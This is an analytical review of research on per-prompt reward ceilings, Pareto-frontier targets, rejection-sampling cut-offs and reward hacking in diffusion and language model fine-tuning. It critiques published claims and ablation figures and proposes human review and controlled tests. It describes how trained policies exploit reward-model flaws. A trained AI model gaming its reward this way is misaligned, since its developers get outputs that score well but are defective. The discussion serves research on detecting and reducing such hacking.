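A high quantile is the simplest alternative. With 50 samples from a bell curve, the 90th percentile is about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. Its sampling error is about 0.24 standard deviations, roughly half that of the maximum. More samples make it more precise without raising it. However, one ordinary output in ten exceeds it, so it works better as a cautious target than as an alarm level.

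The average of the top few scores lies between the two. For the top four of 50, it is about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, with an error of about 0.3. This average still rises with the sample size unless the developer averages a fixed fraction of the scores, such as the top 8 percent.

Spreading the weight over several top scores can also improve an estimate of the expected maximum. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared three estimators for the best result of a search over training settings. The unbiased estimator varied most, while the one with the smallest average squared error was slightly too low on average. When estimating the expected maximum of 50 samples, the latter gives the highest score about 64 percent of the weight and the second-highest 23 percent.

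By fitting a curve to the top scores, a developer can predict the best score among many more samples than they have drawn. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, assume that the upper tail of a prompt's rewards has the shape of a normal distribution, whatever the rest looks like. Their method takes the top 10 percent of scores and finds the normal distribution whose top tenth has the same mean and standard deviation. In any normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the top tenth averages μ + 1.755σ and has a standard deviation of 0.411σ. If the top scores average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.04, then σ is 0.097 and μ is 0.63. The predicted best score among 1,000 samples is 0.63 + 3.24 × 0.097, or about 0.94.

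That prediction is sensitive to the spread of the top scores, which is estimated from only five scores when there are 50 samples. A standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.04 would raise the prediction to 0.98. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which fits a different tail curve to each prompt, notes that using few top scores gives noisy estimates, while using many brings in scores from the middle of the distribution, where the curve no longer fits.

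The evidence for normal tails is good but narrow. In two sets of 5,000 scores, Li and colleagues found that a normal curve explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the top fifth, and they saw a similar pattern in nine further sets. All eleven sets came from one small language model answering competition mathematics problems, and nobody has shown that image rewards have the same shape.

*AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025), an earlier method, doesn't assume a tail shape. It draws a small pilot sample for each prompt, places a smooth bump over each score, and uses the resulting curve to predict how much further samples would raise the maximum. Across 12 pairs of language model and reward model, allocating samples by these predictions generally beat giving every prompt the same number. But the curve puts very little probability above the highest observed score, so it is better for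 deciding where to sample next than for estimating a maximum far above that score.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, warn against any extrapolation beyond the number of samples drawn. They study the true quality of the top-scoring output, which can start to fall at a sample size nobody has tried. Suppose one output in 1,000 is a defective image with a very high score. Fifty samples have only a 5 percent chance of including one, so a curve fitted to them would usually miss the problem. Even an accurate forecast of the highest reward doesn't show whether the output that earns it would be acceptable. It is safer to set each prompt's ceiling at a high quantile of its rewards or the average of its top few, using the same number of samples for every prompt.

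### Rewards with a known limit

Some rewards have the same maximum for every prompt. A program that checks whether an answer is correct returns 0 or 1, so the maximum is 1 for any prompt that has a correct answer. The text-rendering reward that Wang and Ying describe compares the letters in an image with the requested text and also cannot exceed 1. There is no need to estimate the maximum for these rewards, but prompts still differ in how often the policy can reach it.

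Raman and colleagues give an example with two pass-or-fail prompts whose success rates are 0.95 and 0.05. The chance of at least one pass in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate. With 25 attempts, that is almost 1 for the first prompt and 0.72 for the second. The observed maximum will usually be 1 for both, even though one succeeds 19 times as often, so the developer should record the success rate instead of the maximum. A prompt with no passes in 50 attempts may still be solvable, since success rates of up to about 6 percent are compatible with that result at the 95 percent confidence level.

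Even when rewards for all prompts have the same upper limit of 1, the highest reward a model can actually earn can differ between prompts. If the reward model is biased against crowded scenes, for example, even a perfect picture of a crowded scene might never score near 1.

### Ceilings that are too low or too high

A weak base model makes the estimated ceiling too low, because the best acceptable outputs are missing from the sample. Sampling settings also affect the estimate. Wang and Ying kept the prompts and model weights the same but lowered the guidance setting, which controls how strongly an image follows its prompt, from 4.5 to 1.0. The average best-of-128 reward fell from 0.685 to 0.606.

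A developer can reduce this error by adding outputs from stronger models, scored with the same reward model. These outputs can be included because the ceiling covers acceptable outputs from any source, though they would distort a measurement of the policy's own spread. A later version of the same policy is not always a better source. On GenEval2, all four standard training methods that Wang and Ying tested raised the average score of a single image but lowered the average best score among 128 images.

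The opposite error occurs when the top-scoring output already exploits the reward model. Searching for the highest score favours outputs that the reward model overrates, even before any training. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats the search as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring incorrect one. Suppose the rewards of 25 acceptable images are normally distributed with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.05, and those of 25 defective images with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.15. The expected maximum is 0.70 for the acceptable images and 0.79 for the defective ones, so a defective image will usually set the ceiling even though the reward model scores acceptable images higher on average.

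Gui and colleagues observed a case of this in text. They sampled 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and used Tulu to score each answer with and without the question. Answers in the top 1 percent of scores were correct 5.4 percentage points more often than average when the question was included, but 3.1 points less often than average when it was left out. The failure disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question, so the unusual input format probably caused it. In public collections covering several kinds of task, such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation. However, these collections had 32 answers per prompt, so a failure confined to the top 1 percent would be hard to see.

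Image rewards may be more vulnerable. As noted earlier, HPS was barely better than chance at telling sound images from defective ones. Wang and Ying found that reward-trained models scored higher on HPS than the base model, even when each had 128 images per prompt. We can't tell from the scores alone whether those higher-scoring images were acceptable. If they were, the base model's observed maximum was too low as a ceiling. If they were defective, using their scores would make the ceiling too high.

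Someone therefore has to look at the top-scoring outputs. For each prompt, a reviewer can start with the highest-scoring image and work down until they find an acceptable one. That image's reward becomes the observed ceiling. If a developer wants to average the top few acceptable rewards instead, the reviewer continues until enough images have passed. Hiding the scores and mixing in some images with average scores makes it harder for the reviewer to guess which images are suspect.

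Checking three images for each of 5,000 prompts at ten seconds per image takes about 42 hours. A faster first step is to inspect the top image for 200 randomly chosen prompts. If all 200 are acceptable, the true failure rate is probably below 1.5 percent, and the developer may decide to skip the full check. If a noticeable share fail, the developer should correct the estimated ceilings before using them. The check cannot fix a ceiling that is too low, because reviewers see only images that the model produced.

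### Several rewards and the Pareto frontier

If the maximum of each reward is estimated separately, there may be no single image that reaches all of them. The invented example below has four images for one prompt, each scored on two rewards.

| Image | Match to prompt | Human preference | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | none |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | none |
| C | 0.6 | 0.7 | B |
| D | 0.5 | 0.9 | none |

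The maximum for each reward is 0.9, but no image comes close to 0.9 on both. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. B dominates C, but no sampled image dominates A, B or D, so those three form the Pareto frontier. The frontier replaces the single ceiling with several combinations of rewards that the model has achieved.

Ba and colleagues find the frontier by comparing every pair of images. They fill an M-by-M table with 1 where the row's image dominates the column's image and 0 elsewhere. Any image whose column adds up to zero is on the frontier. In the example, only C's column contains a 1, so every image except C is on the frontier.

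The frontier becomes less selective as the number of rewards grows. If the rewards are unrelated, an average of 4.5 out of 50 images are on the frontier with two rewards and about 19 with four, which is how many rewards Ba and colleagues start with. Fewer images are on the frontier if the rewards tend to agree, and more if they conflict.

Using several rewards also does not keep hacked images off the frontier. An image with the single highest score on one reward is on the frontier however badly it scores on the others. If D in the example were an over-saturated picture that scored well only on the preference model, it would still become part of the target. Ba and colleagues define the frontier over acceptable images, but their published algorithm builds it from all the sampled images without checking whether they are acceptable. Reviewers should therefore inspect the whole frontier and then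 recompute it without the images they reject, since a rejected image may have dominated an acceptable one.

### Computing the frontier once or updating it

Ba and colleagues use two versions of the frontier. For the fixed version, they generate 50 images for each of their 5,000 training prompts before training, 250,000 images in total, and store the frontier's rewards. This step took two hours on a cluster of 24 graphics processors, about 12 percent of total training time.

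The updated version compares the images the policy is already generating for the same prompt during training, so it needs no separate set of images beforehand. Each image's targets are the images in the current pool that dominate it. Finding the frontier adds 0.4 milliseconds to a training step of about six seconds.

A fixed frontier is easier to inspect and does not move if the policy starts to exploit a reward, but it can become too low as the policy improves. An updated frontier rises as the policy improves, but it also rises with reward hacking, because a hacked image with a record score immediately becomes a target for other images. Ba and colleagues therefore keep the frontier fixed until they have removed the reward models that showed signs of hacking, and then start updating it. In their training comparison, neither version was better on every measure.

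A developer can also recompute the fixed frontier occasionally, using a version of the policy whose top-scoring images people have checked. Adding the new images to the old pool keeps good images that the policy no longer produces. But the larger pool will raise the observed maxima even if the policy has not improved, so any comparison with the earlier frontier should use equal numbers of images from each version.

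## Setting a reward target in the training loss

Once a developer has estimated each prompt's ceiling, the estimate can serve as a training target. Ba and colleagues argue that it should, because they believe that a single target for all prompts causes reward hacking. They criticize losses of the form

L(x) = C − Σ w_k R_k(x),

where x is an image, R_k(x) is its score from reward model k, w_k is the weight on that reward, and C is one constant for every prompt. They treat C as an upper bound on the combined reward.

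### The argument in steps

The earlier definition of a hacked image also applies to several rewards, with one change. An image now counts as hacked if at least one reward exceeds its ceiling for the prompt and people judge the image worse than every acceptable image.

1. Each prompt i has a highest weighted reward S_i that an acceptable image can earn.
2. S_i differs between prompts.
3. C comes from the upper bounds of the rewards across all prompts, so for some prompts C is greater than S_i.
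4. For those prompts, minimizing the loss drives the weighted reward above S_i, typically by raising some rewards much more than others.
5. At least one reward then exceeds its own ceiling while quality falls below that of every acceptable image, so the image is hacked.

The weak point is the role of C. Training changes the policy's weights θ by following the gradient of the loss, which is

∇L = −Σ w_k ∇R_k.

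The target C does not appear in the gradient, because the gradient of a constant is zero. Setting C to 0.6, 0.9 or 100 gives the same updates and the same final policy, and so does giving each prompt its own constant. With this loss, the choice between a global target and per-prompt targets therefore can't cause or prevent reward hacking.

The linear loss is flawed because it has no target. It favours every increase in reward on every prompt, even above the prompt's ceiling. Prompts with low ceilings may well suffer first, since they have less room for real improvement, but even a prompt with a ceiling of 0.9 has no protection once its images reach 0.9.

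The training methods that Ba and colleagues cite do not depend on a constant. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) maximizes the expected reward, using only its gradient. Similarly, the loss is minus the reward in *ImageReFL* (2025) and minus a weight times the expected reward in *FewStepRL* (2026). A possible exception is *ImageReward* (2023), which passes the reward through a function that is zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Minimizing that function of the raw reward would lower the reward, so the intended input is presumably a constant minus the reward. That constant would affect training, but the paper does not give its value.

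The last step of the proposition has two further gaps. The first is that a weighted reward above S_i doesn't imply that any single reward is above its ceiling. Suppose a prompt's acceptable images score (0.9, 0.5), (0.7, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.9) on two equally weighted rewards. Each reward then has a ceiling of 0.9, and S_i is 0.75. An image that scores 0.85 on both has a weighted reward of 0.85, which is above S_i, but neither reward exceeds its ceiling, so the image does not meet the definition of a hacked image.

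The proposition also includes the claim, without a derivation, that quality falls once the reward passes the ceiling. This would be true by definition if "acceptable" meant "above a fixed level of quality", because an image that scores above the ceiling cannot belong to the acceptable set. But one would still need to show that the policy can produce such images and that the gradient leads to them. In practice, the ceiling is estimated, so an image that scores above it may just be better than the sampled images.

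### Losses in which the target matters

A global target does affect training if the loss behaves differently above and below C. Squared error, (C − R)², pulls the reward towards C from both sides. A hinge loss, max(0, C − R), pushes the reward up until it reaches C and then stops. The table below compares both with the linear loss for the market square (ceiling 0.6) and the apple (ceiling 0.9). The pull is how fast the loss falls as the reward rises.

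| Loss | Pull on the reward | Market square at 0.6, C = 0.9 | Apple at 0.9, C = 0.9 | Either prompt at its ceiling, C = its ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C − R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (C − R)² | 2(C − R) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| max(0, C − R) | 1 below C, 0 from C upwards | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The claim about global targets makes sense for squared error or a hinge. Once both prompts have reached their ceilings, the apple prompt no longer contributes to the gradient, so the whole update comes from the market square prompt, where no real improvement is left. Squared error makes this worse because its gradient grows with the reward's distance from C, so prompts with low ceilings get the largest updates throughout the later part of training.

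Lowering C to 0.6 helps with the market square prompt but limits training on the apple prompt. Under the hinge loss, an apple image gets no further training signal once it scores 0.6. Under squared error, an apple image that scores 0.8 has a pull of −0.4, so training lowers its score. No single value of C suits both prompts, but setting C to each prompt's ceiling removes the conflict.

The target also matters with the linear loss if it determines when training stops. Suppose both prompts start at 0.5, their rewards rise at the same rate, and training stops when the average reaches 0.75, the average of the two ceilings. Both prompts then score 0.75, which is 0.15 above the market square's ceiling and 0.15 below the apple's. A stopping rule should therefore use the share of prompts above their own ceilings as well as the average reward.

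Even a hinge with the right ceiling for each prompt has limits. All prompts share the policy's weights, so an update that makes apples more colourful may also over-saturate market squares, even after the market-square prompt has reached its ceiling and stopped contributing to the gradient. A ceiling also doesn't prevent images from getting worse while they score below it. If the market square's reward rises from 0.4 to 0.55 while its pictures get worse, that is reward hacking in the ordinary sense, but the formal definition excludes it because 0.55 is below the prompt's ceiling of 0.6.

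### Moving images towards the Pareto frontier

Ba and colleagues' method avoids the linear loss, so the choice of target affects its updates. Its targets are the points on each prompt's Pareto frontier, and it uses optimal transport to decide which image should move towards which point. Optimal transport finds the way to move one set of points onto another that minimizes a chosen quantity, which here is the total squared distance between the images' reward scores and those of their targets.

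For example, suppose the policy generates two images with scores of (0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5), and the frontier has points at (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9). The squared distance from each image to its nearer frontier point is 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20, compared with 0.36 to the other point. The plan with the smallest total squared distance therefore pairs each image with its nearer point, and training reduces the remaining distance by pulling the image's scores towards that point. The pull weakens as the gap closes, as with squared error, and images that no frontier point dominates get no pull.

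The published method adds an entropy term, which makes the plan quick to compute but splits each image's weight between several destinations. In the example, 83 percent of each image's weight goes to the nearer point at the default strength of 0.1, but only 54 percent does at a strength of 0.9, which is a nearly even split between the two points.

Training begins with the fixed frontier and all four rewards: CLIP, ICT, HPS and HP. Every 100 steps, a vision-language model checks sample images for visual defects. If it detects any, it drops the reward model it attributes them to and returns training to an earlier checkpoint. In the reported run, it dropped HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600. From step 800, training continued on ICT and HP alone, with the updated frontier.

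In the updated phase, each image is transported separately to the images that dominate it. All the weight starts at that one image, so only one transport plan is possible, and the loss reduces to the average squared distance between the image and those that dominate it.

### What the experiment compared

Ba and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo on 5,000 prompts and tested it on Parti-Prompts, a public set of image prompts. They used the gradient method of Clark and colleagues, sending reward gradients back through the last two of four image-generation steps. They kept the training settings the same in every comparison and used the best checkpoint of each competing method, which gives those methods some of the benefit of early stopping.

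The main results use two new measures that compare each image with one from the untrained model for the same prompt. The joint domination rate (JDR) is the percentage of images that score higher than their counterpart on every reward, and the joint collapse rate (JCR) is the percentage that score lower on every reward. Prompt offsets cancel because each comparison stays within a prompt. JDR₂ covers only ICT and HP, while JDR₄ and JCR₄ cover all four rewards.

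If training changed nothing and the rewards were unrelated, an image would beat its counterpart on each reward half the time by chance. JDR₂ would then be 25 percent, and JDR₄ and JCR₄ would each be 6.25 percent. All three figures would be higher if the rewards tended to agree.

| Training method | JDR₂ | JDR₄ | JCR₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP reward alone | 36.15 | 13.73 | 4.11 |
| Global weighted sum | 28.31 | 13.42 | 2.57 |
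| Weighted-sum bounds, without optimal transport | 29.84 | 13.66 | 3.49 |
| Separate constraints, without optimal transport | 28.25 | 10.78 | 6.68 |
| Fixed frontier only | 34.07 | 7.35 | 7.23 |
| Updated frontier only | 21.51 | 9.38 | 4.04 |
| Fixed frontier and removal of weak rewards | 38.54 | 14.89 | 4.29 |
| Full method | 47.98 | 17.10 | 2.39 |

The global weighted sum in the table weights ICT, HP, CLIP and HPS in the ratio 2:3:2:3. The "weighted-sum bounds" and "separate constraints" variants use ceilings estimated for each prompt, but no optimal transport. They are the paper's closest thing to a direct test of the claim about global targets, and their results give it little support. The weighted-sum bounds variant improves on the global weighted sum by 1.5 points on JDR₂ and 0.2 on JDR₄, but its JCR₄ is worse. Another global run, with weights of 4:4:1:1, reached a JDR₂ of 29.53, so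 changing the global weights alone raises JDR₂ by almost as much. The separate constraints variant is no better than the global weighted sum on JDR₂ and clearly worse on JDR₄ and JCR₄.

It isn't clear, however, that the weighted-sum variant uses a different target for each prompt. The paper says the variant combines the estimated bounds into a weighted average that serves as "a unified optimization target across prompts", which could mean one average for each prompt or one number for all of them. The paper also doesn't give the variant's loss. If the loss is linear, both readings produce the same updates as an ordinary weighted sum, which would explain why the results are so close.

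The separate-constraints variant adds up the squared gaps between each reward and its ceiling for the prompt. It uses the raw reward scales, and within a prompt, ICT scores vary roughly a hundred times as much as HP scores. A typical HP gap is therefore tiny next to an ICT gap, and squaring the gaps widens the difference. The variant's poor results may come from these mismatched scales rather than from the prompt-level targets.

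### Which component earns the gain

The full method's JDR₂ of 47.98 is almost 20 points above the global run's. Much of that gap probably has nothing to do with ceilings, because JDR₂ measures only ICT and HP, the two rewards that the full method keeps, while the global run puts half its weight on CLIP and HPS. In the global run, 86 percent of images beat their counterparts on HPS, compared with 56 percent on HP. Both rewards had the same weight, but HPS scores vary roughly ten times as much as HP scores. A fairer comparison would use a global run trained on ICT and HP alone, with their scales matched, but the paper does not report one.

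The ablation, which adds or removes parts of the method, also suggests that the fixed ceilings, the remedy the theory recommends, account for the least convincing part of the improvement. The fixed frontier with optimal transport, but without removing weak rewards, beat the global run on JDR₂ by almost 6 points. But its JDR₄ of 7.35 and JCR₄ of 7.23 are almost equal, so about as many images got worse on all four rewards as got better. Removing HPS and CLIP from training doubled JDR₄ to 14.89. Adding the updated phase then raised JDR₂ by 9 points, the largest single step on that measure. An updated frontier on its own did badly, so the parts seem to depend on each other.

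The contribution of optimal transport is harder to determine. The ablation row without it has the same JDR₄ (10.78) and JCR₄ (6.68) as the separate-constraints variant. The two rows presumably describe the same run, but JDR₂ is 18.15 in the ablation and 28.25 in the main results. Neither figure isolates the effect of optimal transport, because removing it also seems to have removed the updated phase and the selection of rewards. Raising the entropy strength from 0.1 to 0.9, which should blur the matching considerably, lowered JDR₂ only from 47.98 to 46.05 and JDR₄ from 17.10 to 16.90, so precise matching doesn't appear to matter much.

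The headline gains of 11 points in JDR₂ and 3.4 in JDR₄ are measured against training on HP alone, and the JDR₂ figure for that run looks wrong. Its images beat their counterparts on HP in 90.26 percent of cases and on ICT in 52.45 percent. Even if every image that didn't win on HP won on ICT, 42.71 percent would have won on both, but the table gives a JDR₂ of 36.15. If the win rates are right and cover the same images, the full method's lead in JDR₂ is at most 5.3 points. In most other rows, JDR₂ is close to the product of the two win rates, which for this run would be 47 percent, almost level with the full method.

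The gain in JCR₄ over the global run is small, at 2.57 percent versus 2.39 percent. The published percentages fit a test set of 1,632 images, which would make the difference three images (42 versus 39). The paper reports no repeated runs, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

People also preferred the full method's images. Ten annotators compared pairs of images for 300 prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of real user prompts, and judged how well they matched the prompt and how appealing they looked.

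| Full method compared with | Share of comparisons it won |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 76.34% |
| HP reward alone | 61.29% |
| Global weighted sum | 79.57% |
| Weighted-sum bounds | 73.12% |
| Separate constraints | 68.82% |

Each of these percentages matches a whole number out of 93, but none matches a whole number out of 300, so the final figures may be based on fewer comparisons than the description suggests. With 93 independent comparisons, the 95 percent interval for the result against HP alone would be about 51 to 71 percent. The full method won less often against the two variants with prompt-level bounds than against the global run, so such bounds may help. But the study did not compare those variants with the global run directly, and the gaps could be due to chance.

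The advantage of the whole package does carry over to another training method. With the gradient method from *ImageReward*, the package raised JDR₂ from 24.50 to 31.86 and JDR₄ from 9.24 to 13.54, and lowered JCR₄ from 7.45 to 4.72, compared with a global run. So the package probably works, but the experiments don't separate the possible reasons. *Strong Reward Only*, an abstract on the ICLR website, describes a similar method with the same headline gains, but attributes its success to the reliability of the reward models and does not mention prompt ceilings.

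### Reward hacking when the ceilings are equal

Reward hacking can occur even when every prompt has the same reward ceiling, so unequal ceilings do not appear to be its root cause. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5-Medium with a text-rendering reward, whose maximum a good picture can earn on any prompt. After 600 steps without a KL penalty, text accuracy had risen from 0.58 to 0.93, but the average score from HPSv3, a preference model not used in training, had fallen from 9.70 to 8.11. The pictures had noise and blurred backgrounds. They are hacked by any ordinary standard, but none meets the formal definition of a hacked image, because no image can exceed a ceiling that is also the reward's upper limit.

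Unequal reward ceilings also don't easily explain an older experiment by Clark and colleagues. They trained an image model for aesthetic quality on 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. The images improved at first, then collapsed into very similar high-scoring ones. The prompts were so simple and alike that their ceilings were probably similar.

Reward hacking can therefore happen even when every prompt has the same reward ceiling, though unequal ceilings could still make it worse on some prompts. Most other explanations start with errors in the reward model.

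### Errors in the reward model

Ba and colleagues give weak reward models as a second cause. In their tests, CLIP agreed with human choices between images 60 percent of the time, HPS 73 percent, and ICT and HP 88 percent each. Their method dropped the two weakest, CLIP and HPS, during training. However, ICT and HP come from the same research group as one of the two test datasets, which may favour them. Even these more accurate models eventually produced visual defects when used alone for training, such as edge artifacts with HP and a loss of depth with ICT.

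A reward model can also be accurate overall but miss a specific kind of flaw. As described earlier, Hong and colleagues found that HPS could barely tell sound images from defective ones. Other reward models also missed many defects in the same 202 pairs, although some did better than HPS. The most accurate one scored the sound image higher in 133 pairs, whereas an aesthetic predictor scored the defective image higher in 118, and a reward based on object detection gave both images the same score in 143. The researchers then added a reward for the absence of visual defects, without changing the rest of the training. For the larger of their two image models, training on HPS alone had lowered a realism score from 0.55 to 0.47, and adding the new reward raised it to 0.66. These scores came from GPT-4o rather than human judges, but the improvement is large and required no change to any target.

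Crowded prompts may also show more reward hacking because the reward model overlooks missing details. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) points out that a single score merges object correctness, layout and visual appeal, so an attractive image can score well even if it gets details of the prompt wrong. A developer could easily blame the prompts' low reward ceilings for hacking that this flaw in the reward model caused.

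A reward model can also be accurate on ordinary images and fail on the unusual ones that training produces. He et al. therefore apply the KL penalty only to the roughly 10 percent of images whose scores they trust least, which are those that rank much higher on the training reward than on two other reward models. With this and two further changes to training, text accuracy reached 0.92 after the same 600 steps, while the HPSv3 score stayed at 9.75. They rank images within a training batch, so if a batch mixes prompts, offsets between prompts can affect which images receive the penalty.

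Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to an image fools a classifier. They define sharpness as the drop in reward under the worst small change to an image. As they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, higher sharpness went with lower scores from two other preference models (correlations of −0.80 and −0.67). Sharpness and these scores both change during training, so the correlations alone do not show that sharpness lowers the scores. Stronger evidence of causation is that training on the lowest reward in a small neighbourhood of each image reduced reward hacking, without retraining the reward model.

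The training method may affect how quickly a policy finds these errors. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) argues that sending reward gradients through the image is riskier than using only the scores. Ba and colleagues used reward gradients throughout, so their results may exaggerate the problem for other methods. But reward hacking doesn't require these gradients, since Hong and colleagues and He and colleagues both saw it with methods that use only the scores. A survey, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), lists other proposed causes, including inconsistent human labels in the reward model's training data and the way the sampler adds noise.

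*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a KL penalty slows the rise in reward, but that runs with and without the penalty show similar reward hacking once they reach similar rewards. This fits both the ceiling account and the reward-error account, and suggests that reward hacking depends more on the level of reward than on the number of training steps. The finding supports stopping at a target reward, but doesn't show whether the target should differ between prompts.

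To test directly whether global targets cause reward hacking, one could train two policies with the same hinge loss, reward models and number of steps, one with a global C and one with a reviewed ceiling for each prompt. The global C should equal the average of the ceilings, so that the runs differ only in how they distribute the target across prompts. People would then judge the images without seeing the scores, separately for prompts with low and high ceilings. If global targets do cause reward hacking, the extra defects under the global C should appear mainly on prompts whose ceilings lie below it. Ba and colleagues report only averages over all prompts, which cannot show this pattern.

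## Filtering outputs with one cut-off or with a cut-off for each prompt

A reward target acts through the gradient, while a filter decides which outputs the policy trains on at all. Peng, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, describe a common procedure called rejection sampling. In each round, the current policy generates outputs for a set of prompts, and the developer keeps every output y for prompt x that satisfies

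r(x, y) ≥ τ,

where τ is the cut-off. The policy then learns to reproduce the kept outputs word by word, as it would with examples from human writers, and the next round starts from the updated policy. The paper cites Meta's Llama 2 for this method. It also mentions reinforced self-training, a method from the same year that trains a policy on its own high-scoring outputs. The researchers point out that both methods consider only the reward score and ignore how varied the kept outputs are.

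### Three ways to set the cut-off

The simplest filter, a global threshold, keeps every output whose score reaches a fixed value, so the number of kept outputs varies. A developer who needs a training set of a certain size can instead pool the outputs for all prompts and keep, say, the top 30 percent. This still applies one cut-off to every prompt, but the cut-off depends on the scores. A third option is to keep the top 30 percent of each prompt's outputs, which gives every prompt its own cut-off and an equal share of the training set.

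Centering rewards on each prompt's average before pooling them comes close to the third option. An output then passes if its reward exceeds its prompt's average by a set amount, and prompts with a wider spread of rewards contribute slightly more outputs.

Ba and colleagues measured three CLIP score distributions, with means of 0.2205, 0.1421 and 0.2956 and standard deviations of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.03. The table uses these figures to show how much the choice of cut-off method matters. It assumes that the scores are normally distributed and that each prompt has the same number of images.

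| Rule | Kept for prompt 1 | Kept for prompt 2 | Kept for prompt 3 | Prompt 3's share of the kept set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global threshold of 0.25 | 16% | 0.3% | 94% | 85% |
| Top 30% of the pool | 6% | 0.1% | 84% | 93% |
| Top 30% of the pool after centering | 28% | 33% | 28% | 31% |
| Top 30% within each prompt | 30% | 30% | 30% | 33% |

With a global threshold of 0.25, 85 percent of the training images come from prompt 3. If each prompt has 50 images, prompt 2 will contribute none about five times out of six. Keeping the top 30 percent of the pool instead raises the cut-off to 0.266, which makes the imbalance worse.

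Using a cut-off for each prompt can also give odd results. The cut-offs for prompts 1, 2 and 3 are 0.236, 0.163 and 0.311, so the rule accepts an image for prompt 2 that scores 0.17 and rejects one for prompt 3 that scores 0.30. This makes sense if CLIP scores prompt 2 lower whatever the image. But if the images for prompt 2 match their prompt badly, a third of the training set will be poor examples. We therefore need an independent measure of quality to compare the rules.

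### Moving a cut-off to new prompts

A global threshold also has to work on prompts that the developer did not use to set it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this with their six main reward models. They split the HelpSteer prompts in half, chose the score that kept 30 percent of the answers on one half, and applied it as the cut-off to the other half and to HelpSteer2. Each cell below gives two results, one for each half used to set the cut-off.

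| Reward model | Kept on the other half of HelpSteer | Kept on HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 26%, 33% | 46%, 49% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 30%, 30% | 33%, 32% |
| Tulu-3 | 30%, 31% | 49%, 50% |
| ArmoRM | 26%, 35% | 54%, 57% |
| URM | 27%, 32% | 58%, 60% |
| DPA | 29%, 34% | 54%, 57% |

Within HelpSteer, the cut-offs kept 26 to 35 percent of answers. Each half has only about 189 prompts, so chance alone could produce differences of that size. On HelpSteer2, the cut-offs for five of the six models kept 46 to 60 percent, up to twice as many answers as intended.

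The higher pass rate on HelpSteer2 may partly reflect better answers. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average helpfulness of the kept answers was between 0.13 points lower and 0.22 points higher than on the half of HelpSteer that set the cut-off, though this comparison is rough because different people rated the two datasets. However, the share of kept answers rated below 2 rose from 0.4–3.1 percent to 3.4–8.5 percent.

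A developer who needs a fixed amount of data should therefore fix the fraction of answers accepted and let the cut-off score vary. A developer who needs answers to meet a minimum standard has a better reason to fix the cut-off score, but should check a sample of the accepted answers whenever the source of the prompts changes.

### Centering lowered the quality of the selected answers

If differences in reward between prompts were mostly arbitrary, removing them should improve a filter. The same study tested this on the 378 HelpSteer prompts with four rated answers each. The researchers used two small language models to generate twelve more answers to each prompt, then centered each rated answer's reward by subtracting the average reward of those twelve. They kept the top 30 percent of the rated answers, or 454, once by raw reward and once by centered reward.

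Centering lowered the average helpfulness of the selected answers for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

| Reward model | Helpfulness, raw selection | Share of answers replaced | Helpfulness of answers removed | Helpfulness of answers added | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 3.27 | 50% | 3.31 | 2.65 | −0.33 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 3.24 | 50% | 3.24 | 2.71 | −0.26 |
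| URM | 3.28 | 31% | 3.27 | 2.79 | −0.15 |
| Tulu-3 | 3.20 | 38% | 3.15 | 2.76 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM | 3.33 | 28% | 3.30 | 2.84 | −0.13 |
| DPA | 3.31 | 23% | 3.21 | 2.92 | −0.07 |

The change in average helpfulness equals the share of answers replaced times the average helpfulness of the answers added minus that of the answers removed. For the first model, that is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31), or −0.33. Random selection would give an average helpfulness of 2.83, so centering removed three quarters of this model's advantage over chance, compared with about a seventh of DPA's.

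Centering does not change the order of answers to the same prompt, so the whole drop in average rating comes from changing how many answers the filter keeps from each prompt. Suppose prompt A has four answers with ratings of 4, 4, 3 and 3 and rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Prompt B's answers have ratings of 2, 1, 1 and 0 and rewards of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Keeping the top half by raw reward selects all of A's answers, with an average rating of 3.5. After centering, A's four answers have the same scores as B's, so the filter keeps the best two from each prompt and the average falls to 2.75.

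The HelpSteer results follow this pattern. After centering, 29 to 102 fewer of the 454 selected answers came from the third of prompts with the best-rated answers, and 28 to 91 more came from the third with the worst-rated answers.

Even with raw scores, the reward models' main weakness was choosing between prompts. The researchers calculated the best average rating a filter could reach if it took each prompt's answers in the reward model's order but could choose how many to take from each prompt. Selections based on raw scores fell 0.36 to 0.48 points short of that. Also correcting the order within prompts would have added only 0.04 to 0.06 points. No real filter could recover the whole shortfall, because the ideal selection uses the human ratings, including their errors, and each answer had only one rater.

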